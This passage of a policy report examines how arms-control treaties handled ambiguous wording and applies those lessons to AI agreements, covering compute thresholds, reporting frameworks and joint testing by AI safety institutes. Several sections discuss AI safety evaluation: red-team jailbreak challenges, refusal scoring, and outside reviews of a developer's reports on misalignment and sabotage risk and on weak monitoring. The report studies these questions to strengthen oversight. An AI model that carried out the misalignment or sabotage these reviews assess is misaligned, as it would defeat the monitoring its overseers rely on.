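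The Soviets accepted another American statement from the same day. The two sides had agreed not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of their missile silos. Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, said this limited any increase to 10–15%, and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this matched the Soviet understanding. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an exchange like this is part of a treaty's context, whereas the rejected definition of "heavy" is evidence only of what the United States wanted.

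Even the accepted rule did not specify how the limit applied to depth and diameter together. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so a 15% increase in depth adds 15% to its volume, the same increase in diameter adds 32% (1.15² = 1.32), and an increase in both adds 52% (1.15³ = 1.52). Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, told Congress in 1972 that the two sides had not meant to allow the full increase in both dimensions, but the agreed sentence did not rule it out.

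American officials had also assumed that a much larger missile would not fit into the old silos. The SS-19 did fit, and American intelligence detected no silo that exceeded the limit. The Soviet Union had apparently kept to the precise rule while defeating the American purpose behind it.

The second agreement, SALT II, addressed both problems in 1979. It limits the increase in a silo's volume to 32%, which is what a 15% increase in diameter alone would produce, and lets each side choose which dimensions to change (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). It also defines a heavy missile as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, payload) than the heaviest light missile in service when the treaty was signed. A common understanding in the State Department's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive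 Arms* (1979) identifies that missile as the SS-19.

The missile that the United States had tried to classify as heavy thus became the upper limit for light missiles. The two governments agreed on a definition only after the Soviet Union had deployed the missiles the United States had hoped to keep out of service. SALT II never entered into force, so no dispute under a binding treaty tested the new wording.

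### Statements, declarations and reservations

In September 1979, the current and former American commissioners to the body that discussed compliance with these agreements told the Senate committee that unilateral statements did not bind the Soviet Union. Senator John Glenn said that earlier testimony had treated Soviet silence as acceptance. Sidney Graybeal, the former commissioner, disagreed, saying that a government keeps the most freedom to act later by staying silent. By that reasoning, the American silence about Wang Yi's definitions of "respect" and "fairness" in 2026 was not consent.

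A unilateral statement can help the other side. In April 1972, the United States explained what it would count as testing a radar for missile defence, and exempted radars used for safety or measurement at test ranges. When Washington later complained that a Soviet air-defence radar had apparently tracked missiles in flight, Moscow replied that the treaty did not limit the use of radars for safety or measurement. Graybeal thought the American statement might have done harm.

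Such statements are more useful when a government announces what it will itself do. Senator Jacob Javits gave the example of telling Moscow, before ratification, that the United States would keep sharing nuclear information with its European allies. Both commissioners agreed that this could help, since a party that ratifies after such a warning can hardly claim surprise.

States joining a treaty with many parties often make these statements formally, as reservations or interpretive declarations. Under the Vienna Convention, a statement that changes a provision's legal effect is a reservation, whatever the state calls it. Drafters can ban reservations, as the Framework Convention on AI does with one exception for federal states. But a ban encourages states to present their reservations as declarations. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea therefore allows declarations only if they do not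 purport to change the treaty's legal effect.

A ban on reservations can still lead back to the original dispute. Suppose A joins the testing treaty with a declaration that "deploy" means "release to the public". A calls this an interpretation, while B calls it a forbidden reservation because it removes internal models from the treaty. They can't decide who is right without first knowing what "deploy" means. A deadline for declarations would help more. If states had to file them before the treaty entered into force, and the others had 90 days to object, the parties would at least discover their disagreement early. The treaty would also need to specify whether a state that doesn't object has accepted the declaration.

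### Definitions, lists and matched texts

SALT II often defined weapons by features that the other side could observe. A satellite cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile in its silo. If either side had tested a type of launcher with a missile that carried several independently aimed warheads, nearly all launchers of that type counted as having such missiles. This rule overcounted but left little room for dispute. The Soviet Union also agreed to give 31 tanker aircraft visible differences from the bombers they resembled.

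Definitions tend to need further definitions. The treaty's definition of throw-weight included "other appropriate devices" for releasing warheads, so the parties had to agree on which devices those were. For some devices, the answer depended on whether they could add more than 1,000 metres per second to a warhead's velocity.

A list can settle only present cases. SALT II listed four types of aircraft as "currently" heavy bombers, then added a clause for future types that could perform the same mission in a "similar or superior" manner. That clause avoided a repeat of the ABM Treaty dispute over the word "currently", but it left the criteria for future bombers to later talks.

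Both sides must also accept the list. During the ABM Treaty negotiations, the American delegation gave the Soviet delegation a list of missile-defence test ranges that did not include the Kamchatka Peninsula. The Soviet delegation neither confirmed nor denied that the list was complete. When the Americans questioned a new radar on Kamchatka in 1975, the Soviet government replied that the peninsula had already been a test range in 1972.

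Matching the terms in each language also prevents the two sides from talking about different things. SALT II paired the Soviet and American names for each weapon, identifying the Soviet RS-18 as the missile the Americans called the SS-19. An agreement between the United States and China could similarly pair "super intelligence" with the Chinese term for AI, and specify whether *anquan* covers accidents, cyberattacks or both. The two sides may still disagree about how to classify something, as when the American and Soviet governments agreed on which missile the SS-19 was but argued over whether it was heavy.

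### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine most of these tools in one proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent the development of artificial superintelligence until developers could build it safely.

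The preamble gives one main reason for the agreement, that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people. This would help an interpreter more than several unranked aims in a summit declaration would. Article I then bans activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence "as described in this Agreement". Because of the last phrase, the reader has to look to the later articles for the limits of the ban, which could otherwise cover almost any work in computer science.

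Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft requires the parties to presume that any developer that exceeds the computation limits without authorisation aims to create superintelligence. The parties would then argue about how much computation the developer used, which is easier to establish than what it intended. But the same presumption would apply to a hospital group that exceeded the limits to train a model to read X-rays.

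The draft would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters. On that definition alone, A would probably win the argument over synthetic data.

The draft also bans groups of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in the 16-bit format the draft uses as a standard. To reach 10²⁴ operations, they would need

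10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years at full capacity and four years at half capacity. This makes an illegal run on the largest unmonitored group impractical. But the same chips could reach 10²² operations in one to two weeks, so the chip limit does much less to stop a developer from skipping the approval process.

Training runs above 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list. A new technique would be illegal until the coalition's technical body approved it, which would prevent new technology from making the text outdated, as happened with the ABM Treaty. Developers could still dispute whether a modified technique was new. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block changes to the list.

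Scher and colleagues leave many other details, including a more exact definition of an AI chip, to annexes that experts can revise without renegotiating the whole treaty. This is useful because the numbers may need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years to allow the same capabilities. The draft would restrict research to slow this trend, but if the restrictions failed, the parties would have to agree on repeated cuts.

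Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers. But they worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to seek superintelligence by other methods.

### When the limits should end

The parties to such an agreement would also need to know when they could relax it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) calls the event that allows a higher limit a relaxation condition. Ideally, the condition would be unambiguous and would show whether the danger had fallen, but these qualities usually conflict.

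A fixed date is the least ambiguous condition, but AI may be no safer when that date arrives. Scher and colleagues include an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work among their suggested conditions. This relates more directly to the risk, but one signatory might consider it met when 70% of experts agreed and another only when nearly all did.

The table gives some of Finke's grades. The second column also covers whether the parties could produce evidence that they all trusted.

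| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Tracks the real risk | Unambiguous and provable | Preserves national sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None written into the treaty | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low |
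| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and the high grade for incidents seems generous because there is so little agreement on what counts as one. Finke also points out that people will try to manipulate whatever condition the treaty uses. Developers would work to satisfy its wording, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

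A safety test that Finke describes shows how a measurable condition can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the treaty had required only that no tester succeed on all ten cases in 3,000 hours, the parties would have relaxed the limit because of a result that the public soon overturned.

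Finke would postpone the choice. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the relaxation conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The delay would give them time to learn which conditions are realistic, but they would then have the dispute when each side knew whether it was ahead. The treaty would also have to specify what happens if they agree on neither option.

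Individual states could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, to give the remaining parties some time to respond. The 1972 missile agreement had a similar clause, which let each side decide whether such events had occurred. Other states may not accept the departing state's decision, however. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and some states, including the United States, still do not recognise the withdrawal.

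### Firm and flexible wording

Comparing compliance with firm and vague clauses is an imperfect test of whether precise wording works. Negotiators tend to use vague wording for the hardest tasks, so the comparison partly measures difficulty. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) largely avoids this problem by studying the Paris Principles of 1991. These are non-binding recommendations on how countries should design national human rights institutions, the independent bodies that monitor a government's conduct. Four people drafted them at a three-day workshop, and the other participants adopted them without debate. With little time or information, the drafters could not easily reserve weak wording for difficult features.

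Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards institutions in 107 countries had when they were founded. The Principles recommend eight of the safeguards firmly, mostly with "shall", and nine weakly, often with "may". They omit the other five. Before 1991, the firmly and weakly recommended safeguards were about equally common, at 63% and 64%. Experts later judged the two groups equally difficult to introduce.

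Among institutions created after the workshop, the estimated probability of having a safeguard was 0.55 if the Principles omitted it and 0.74 if they recommended it firmly. Safeguards that the Principles recommended weakly were not detectably more common than those they omitted. The next table compares institutions created before and after the workshop.

| Type of state | Wording | Probability before | Probability after |
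|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | Firm | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Democracies | Weak | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Authoritarian states | Firm | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Authoritarian states | Weak | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The fall from 0.64 to 0.44 suggests that authoritarian governments adopted the firm recommendations and put less effort into the weak ones. This result is more tentative than the first, because the earlier and later institutions belong to different countries. But Chile shows how this could happen in a country that had recently emerged from dictatorship. When Chile designed its institution, a minister defended withholding the power to hear individual complaints by pointing out that the Principles did not require it.

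Something similar may happen with AI, since most AI agreements are also non-binding and mix firm and flexible promises. Linos and Pegram consider human rights a hard test because a government cannot deter another's abuses by threatening to mistreat its own citizens. In arms control, the prospect of retaliation gives states another reason to comply.

However, anyone can read the law that creates a human rights institution, while much of what an AI agreement would regulate happens inside laboratories and armed forces. Linos and Pegram also measured what governments adopted, not whether they interpreted the wording the same way, and they warn that weak wording may do better in agreements that states negotiate themselves. Firm wording did not persuade every company to publish a safety framework after Seoul, though it made the missing frameworks easy to identify. The study therefore supports predicting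 that signatories will favour the firm parts of an AI agreement over the flexible parts, but its probabilities should not be applied to AI agreements.

### The case for leaving words open

Vague wording can bring in states that would refuse a stricter text. *Climate Change Agreements* (Bellinger 2016) describes a paper by Sue Biniaz, long the State Department's leading environmental lawyer, on punctuation and 30 other ways climate negotiators resolved differences. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have created human rights institutions sooner if the firm recommendations had been looser. An AI agreement without China would lose much of its value, so this is a serious argument for flexible wording.

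Precise terms can also become outdated, as a fixed compute threshold would, or encourage parties to comply only technically, as the silo rule did. An open term such as "heavy" at least lets a party argue that a new weapon violates the agreement's purpose, though in 1975 that argument did not lead to the removal of any SS-19s.

Negotiators can state a broad principle and attach precise rules for the cases that worry them most, as the superintelligence draft does with its presumption. The principle covers new methods, but the parties may disagree about its meaning, as with any vague clause. Open wording works best where each party can tolerate the others' choices, such as how they treat private companies under the Framework Convention. It is riskier for weapons, where one government may mistake permitted conduct for an attack.

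### Rewriting "major military actions"

In one of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen understanding, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A more precise clause might read as follows, with invented numbers:

1. No Party shall carry out a major military action in which an AI system selects targets unless a human commander has approved the action.
2. A major military action is (a) any attack on another Party's territory or armed forces, or (b) any attacks under a single order that use more than 50 weapons within 24 hours.
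3. The commander's approval must specify the type of target, the area and a period of no more than 12 hours.
4. Paragraph 1 does not apply to a system that intercepts incoming missiles while an operator can stop it.

This settles several of the earlier cases. The warship's missile defence is legal, even if it fires 300 times in a night. Drones that hunt tanks out of radio contact are legal for up to 12 hours if a commander has approved the area and type of target. But each gain in precision has a cost:

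- **Evasion.** Against an enemy that is not a party, a commander could send 49 drones without approval, or divide 80 between two orders.
- **Fewer signatories.** A government that wants to ban drones it cannot recall would lose that argument in the text itself and might refuse to sign.
- **Gaps.** An attack on computer networks may not use any "weapons", so the drafters would need another definition to cover it.
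- **Empty approval.** A commander could meet every requirement in paragraph 3 in a few seconds, without considering whether the attack was wise.
- **Secrecy.** The other side could not see the order, and a government that disclosed it might reveal its war plans.
- **Ageing.** Fifty weapons may seem a large number now but a small one once armies use thousands of drones at a time.

Moving the numbers to an annex would help keep them up to date, provided both governments agreed to each change. Paragraph 2(a) avoids the numerical problems altogether. It covers the attacks that the United States and China have most reason to fear from each other, and a single drone is enough to trigger it. The paragraph might therefore be worth keeping even if negotiators could not agree on any of the numbers.

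## How reporting and joint testing expose differences

Even when a clause is exact, each signatory applies it privately, and the others learn how only if they can see the steps it took. In the earlier example of a limit on training operations, A's company was within the limit by A's count but over it by B's, which included synthetic data. If the treaty's annual report has to state only whether any training exceeded the limit, A can honestly answer "no", and neither side discovers that they count differently. But if A has to report separate totals for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, B can add them up and see that the company is over the limit by B's count.

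Reporting and joint testing expose differences in interpretation when signatories apply the agreed words to comparable facts, in enough detail for someone to compare the results. They fail if a reporting form repeats a disputed word without defining it, because each signatory then answers using its own definition. They also fail if the only people who can see the differences have to keep them secret.

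Four arrangements for AI agreements show how this works in practice, though one of them has yet to start.

| Arrangement | What participants submit | Who reviews it | What becomes public | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Answers to a questionnaire | OECD staff, for completeness only | All the answers | 60 reports, many of them hard to compare |
| Joint tests by AI safety institutes | Test results on the same models | The institutes themselves | Reports on the exercises | Scoring and translation affect results |
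| EU code of practice | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | The EU AI Office | Summaries, where systemic risk makes them necessary | Too early to judge; enforcement powers date from August 2026 |
| Framework Convention | Reports on how each party applies the treaty | The Conference of the Parties | The Conference will decide | None, because the treaty is not in force |

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

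The G7 group of large advanced economies launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in May 2023. Its code of conduct encourages AI developers to take 11 actions, including identifying risks and reporting on them publicly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a voluntary reporting framework for the code. The original version of the framework opened in February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*).

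OECD staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for inaccurate answers or for conduct that contradicts its report, but it would depend on others to find the evidence.

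At the end of November 2026, the OECD listed 60 reports from about 44 organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean school. No Chinese developer had reported, and neither had Meta or Mistral AI, although both helped to shape the questionnaire. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in the first round had not filed again, though the rules call for a report every 12 months. They included Amazon and SoftBank, which had both pledged in May to use the new version of the form, according to the OECD (2026).

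Differences in interpretation are harder to notice than missing reports, as the answers on risk thresholds show. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* begins by asking how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks", and leaves the organisation to define "unreasonable".

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers with two scales. On the first, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. On the second, which covers all the company's risks, an unacceptable risk is "above tolerance", but the answer does not specify the tolerance. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence that refers the reader to a section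 of the company's website.

The answers on outside testing differ in the same way. OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo Research. It also said that more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had worked on GPT-4o before its launch. Anthropic again referred readers to its website. It put less on the form, but that does not show that it used fewer outside testers.

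Links in these reports can also mislead readers, because companies change their web pages. Anthropic's 2025 report referred readers to its website for the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Someone who follows the reference now may find the new policy and, without a dated copy of the old one, assume it reflects how Anthropic had always understood the code.

The first reports also varied in length and scope. According to Bogen and colleagues, Anthropic's was 10 pages long, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. Of the 24 reports they studied, 13 described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models and ten mixed the two. Many companies did not make clear which safeguards they already used and which they only planned. Few gave figures, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge how well their tests worked. Bogen and colleagues attribute part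 of this to the reporting form, because many of its questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?"

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Some had written for regulators, others for business customers or the general public. Several had been unsure whether to describe particular models or the whole company. Ema and colleagues also observed that organisations used "safety", "quality" and "transparency" with different nuances, and proposed a shared glossary.

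That is the clearest sign that the framework exposes differences in language. But most of these differences concern how organisations read the questions, and two companies that misunderstood the form in different ways might still agree about what the code requires. Similar answers can also hide disagreement. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that developers of highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. But when Stelling and colleagues examined twelve developers' safety frameworks, every one scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" without giving any condition that an outsider could measure. Developers may therefore agree that they need thresholds but disagree about where to set them.

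Some participants objected strongly when Ema and colleagues showed them a sample ranking of reports, and the OECD notes a fear that rankings would penalise honesty. A company that admits to a failed test could rank below one that does not mention its tests, but publishing the answers side by side achieves little if nobody compares them.

In May 2026 the OECD introduced version 2.0 of its reporting framework, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI systems. This should reduce confusion about which role to describe. The OECD's next analysis will cover reports filed by 1 September 2026, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. To make their thresholds comparable, companies would still need to give figures or at least concrete cases.

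### Several institutes, one model

Government institutes can avoid some of these problems by testing the same model and comparing their results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed without the word "safety", has held three joint exercises. Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, summarises the first two.

| | First exercise, November 2024 | Second exercise, February 2025 |
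|---|---|---|
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B |
| Tests | School mathematics, questions about a given passage, and general knowledge in several languages | Safety tests in ten languages, and tests of hacking ability |
| Main lessons | Multilingual testing is feasible, but the institutes need consistent methods | Scoring is partly subjective, translation is imperfect and automated grading has limits |

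The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, was partly about the institutes' own methods. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the institutes wanted to find out whether results changed with the language of the test. They also compared AI graders with human ones.

Translation can change what a test measures. An English request for help getting rid of a neighbour could mean persuading him to move or killing him. If a translator chooses a phrase that can only mean killing, a model may refuse in that language and answer in English, even though its safeguards are the same in both languages. Two governments that tested the model only in their own languages would disagree about how safe it was.

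Scoring can also hide a real difference. Suppose institutes in A and B each put 1,000 dangerous requests to their own country's model, and each model sometimes declines but then gives part of the answer. A's institute counts that as a refusal, and B's counts it as a failure. The two models could then get the same score even though A's fully refuses less often.

| Model | Refuses | Declines but partly helps | Helps fully | Score by A's rule | Score by B's rule |
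|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 910 | 50 | 40 | 96% | 91% |
| B's | 960 | 30 | 10 | 99% | 96% |

If each institute tests only its own model, both report a refusal rate of 96%. Both models would pass under a treaty that required 95%, although A's helps fully with four times as many requests as the other. Nobody would have a reason to ask how the other side scores answers. In a joint test of A's model, one institute would report 96% and the other 91%, and they would soon find the cause by reading the same answers.

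The network's exercises served to improve methods, not to check whether anyone had kept an agreement. The first two used models whose weights anyone can download, so the institutes did not need a developer's confidential information. A dispute over compliance would more likely involve a closed model, which a foreign institute would have more trouble accessing.

The third exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and tested for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI, the British institute, lists the European Commission and eight countries as participants: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States, which had helped to lead the first exercise, is not listed, and China does not belong to the network. If the United States and China share best practices for testing, as Bessent expected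 in November 2026, they could begin by scoring the same answers from one openly available model. Each would learn what the other counts as a failure without having to reveal any secrets.

### The AI Office and its taskforce

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can compare documents that the public never sees. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice must send the office their safety framework, a report on each model that the chapter covers, and reports of serious incidents. They have to publish summaries of the framework and model reports only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for companies that sign on whether they adhere to the code.

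The AI Office is well placed to notice divergent readings because it receives developers' model reports. If one developer counted only the risk its model adds to that from rivals' models (the marginal reading) and another counted all the risk from its model, the AI Office could compare their reports and ask which approach the code permits.

It can also raise the matter in the Signatory Taskforce. Signatories set up this group, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the code coherently, according to the European Commission. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed model safety, systemic risk management and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Regular discussions could settle how to interpret the code before a company builds a product around a different interpretation.

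The arrangement also has weaknesses. Because the AI Office keeps most of the documents confidential, outsiders may not learn that two companies read the code differently. A reading worked out among signatories could also influence how the Commission applies the AI Act to Meta, which did not sign the code. Meta could challenge that reading before the EU's Court of Justice. Because the Commission's enforcement powers are still so new, the taskforce is better evidence that the procedure is useful than that it has produced agreement.

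### Reports to the Conference of the Parties

Article 24 of the Framework Convention requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that. Each party must describe what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address the risks from private companies. If the treaty entered into force on 1 April 2027, the earliest date in the example above, the first reports would be due by 1 April 2029.

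The reports will cover how the treaty applies to private actors, on which parties have already made different choices. The EU declared on ratification that it would apply the treaty's principles to them through its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, whereas Ukraine chose the looser option. The declarations don't establish what either party will do for someone whom an AI system has treated unfairly.

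How much the reports reveal will depend on their format, which the Conference has to choose. In the earlier example of countries C and D, D relied on a voluntary code for recruiters that no recruiter had joined. If parties only have to list the measures they have taken, D can list the code and appear to have acted. If they also have to report how many recruiters have joined and how many complaints those recruiters have handled, D has to report zero for both. C can then ask whether D considers such a code "appropriate".

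The governments that write the form will have to fill it in, which gives them a reason to leave out awkward questions. Their reports will probably reveal little about the disputes over national security described earlier, because a government that exempts an intelligence programme need not explain what the programme does. Article 26 partly makes up for this by requiring each party to have effective oversight mechanisms. A national regulator that finds a problem could publish it even if the government's report does not mention it.

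### An outside review of Anthropic

Someone can judge what a public report leaves out only by seeing material the company withheld, which Anthropic has allowed for some of its risk reports. These are company documents, not reports under an international obligation, so they provide no direct evidence of how states or developers interpret an agreement. But they show how much readers' judgement can change when they see more of the evidence.

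In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR assessed the claim in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. The same conclusion could therefore be wrong for a more capable model.

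METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version could have given readers too favourable an impression even if every sentence in it was accurate.

Outside review can also lead to changes in the public text. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work of its users or developer. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the 11 February version and then a revised document on 3 March, and METR expected the public report to change accordingly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another report's section on automated AI research and again expected the public version to change. METR published an appendix on how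 the two versions of its own review differed.

A reviewer who has seen both the full and redacted versions of a report can also tell the public whether the redactions matter, which the public cannot judge alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, so readers could place more trust in the public text. In the October review, by contrast, the withheld examples did affect the conclusion.

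Outside review also has limits. METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement with Anthropic is not strong evidence of safety. METR also needed the company's consent, which a developer with more to hide might refuse. The Hiroshima framework reaches about 44 organisations, far more than METR could study in similar depth. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that some participants already use third-party audits or expert panels. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of their reports outsiders have audited, who did the audits and what they found. This would help readers decide how far to trust a report, even if most of it remained the company's own account.

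### Similar language without similar conduct

The main objection to shared reporting forms is that companies and governments may learn to give similar answers even when they behave differently. Compliance departments can copy the same model answer until they all describe their approach to risk as "multi-layered". The shared vocabulary would then make it harder to see where signatories interpret an agreement differently.

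The Hiroshima reports partly support this objection. Companies described their procedures in general terms and often mixed present practice with plans, so similar answers would have been weak evidence of similar conduct. But the first round had not produced much common language either. Reports differed in length, audience and subject, and companies used the same words to mean different things. Some participants told researchers that the work had improved coordination and clarified responsibilities inside their companies, which would be a change in conduct. Most of the evidence for this comes from organisations that chose to take part and have a reason to think the effort worthwhile.

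METR's October review is stronger evidence for the objection, since the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse than the public material did. It also suggests that letting an outsider see the cases behind the general description would help. Joint tests address the problem more directly because the institutes compare what the same model did. But if each institute scores its own model, two models with the same score can still behave differently, as the invented refusal scores show.

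A better form would therefore have signatories apply their rules to the same case, which the original Hiroshima questionnaire does not do. The OECD could describe the theft of a model's weights on a Friday night and ask each developer when it would report the theft, to whom, and under which part of the code. The Conference of the Parties could ask governments whether a particular voluntary code would satisfy the treaty. Signatories could answer without revealing secrets, and readers could compare the answers quickly. A company might still promise to report within a day and then wait a month after a real theft, but its earlier answer would make it much harder for the company to claim that it had read the agreement differently.

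## How disputes over meaning are settled

Once two signatories know that they read a clause differently, they can negotiate, ask all the parties to decide, or use a procedure that produces a result without the loser's consent. No dispute over an AI agreement has yet gone through any of these routes, so the evidence comes mainly from arms control and UN sanctions.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union a consultative commission, a standing body where either party could raise questions of meaning and compliance. Its commissioners met in private at least twice a year. They could agree on statements about the treaty, but neither side could outvote the other. This worked fairly well for technical questions. After the United States complained that a Soviet air-defence radar appeared to have tracked missiles, the commission agreed in 1978 on what counted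 as testing equipment "in an ABM mode".

In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because one deep inland could also help guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land.

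The Soviet side replied that the radar would track satellites. The treaty's agreed statements exempted radars for that purpose, so this would have been a complete defence if true. American officials answered that the radar looked like known Soviet early-warning radars and faced the wrong way for tracking satellites. The Soviet Union also objected to new American radars outside the United States, in Greenland and England. The United States said it was only modernising sites that had existed in 1972. This second dispute did concern the treaty's text, because the two sides disagreed about whether replacing an old radar meant deploying a new one.

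The Soviet government's claim that its Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites was an excuse for breaching the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The government let three members of the US Congress visit the site in September 1987 and stopped construction the next month. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had openly violated the treaty.

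The commission obliged the Soviet government to give a specific defence, which American experts could then test against the radar's position and design. It also gave the United States a way to pursue its complaint without leaving the treaty. But Mikhail Gorbachev's government eventually admitted the violation because it wanted new arms agreements more than the unfinished radar, not because of the six years of talks.

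### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It created a consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, and allowed on-site inspections until 2001.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the charge in November 2018. The treaty let a party test missiles meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with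 a forbidden range. Russia answered that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres.

Russia charged in turn that the American missile-defence base in Romania broke the treaty, because it used a type of launcher that also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Washington said that the Romanian version could fire only interceptors and so was not a cruise missile launcher, while Russia thought its similarity to the naval version was enough to make it one. In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a launcher of that type on land. The test did not show that the Romanian launchers could do the same, but it made the Russian complaint harder to dismiss.

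The commission met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in December 2017. Both governments could present their cases, but neither could demand an inspection, and the United States would not reveal its intelligence sources. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow. American officials stayed away because they could learn little about the missile's range from seeing it parked. The United States announced its withdrawal the following month and left the treaty in August.

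Both governments accepted the 500-kilometre limit but disagreed about what the 9M729 missile could do, so better wording would not have saved the treaty. Russia had also deployed the missile by then and refused to destroy it. The United States had another reason to leave, because China had many missiles of the banned kind and no treaty limiting them, as President Trump said publicly in 2018. Consultation can do little when one party wants to keep the weapon and the other has come to doubt the value of the rule.

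### A vote on sedative gases

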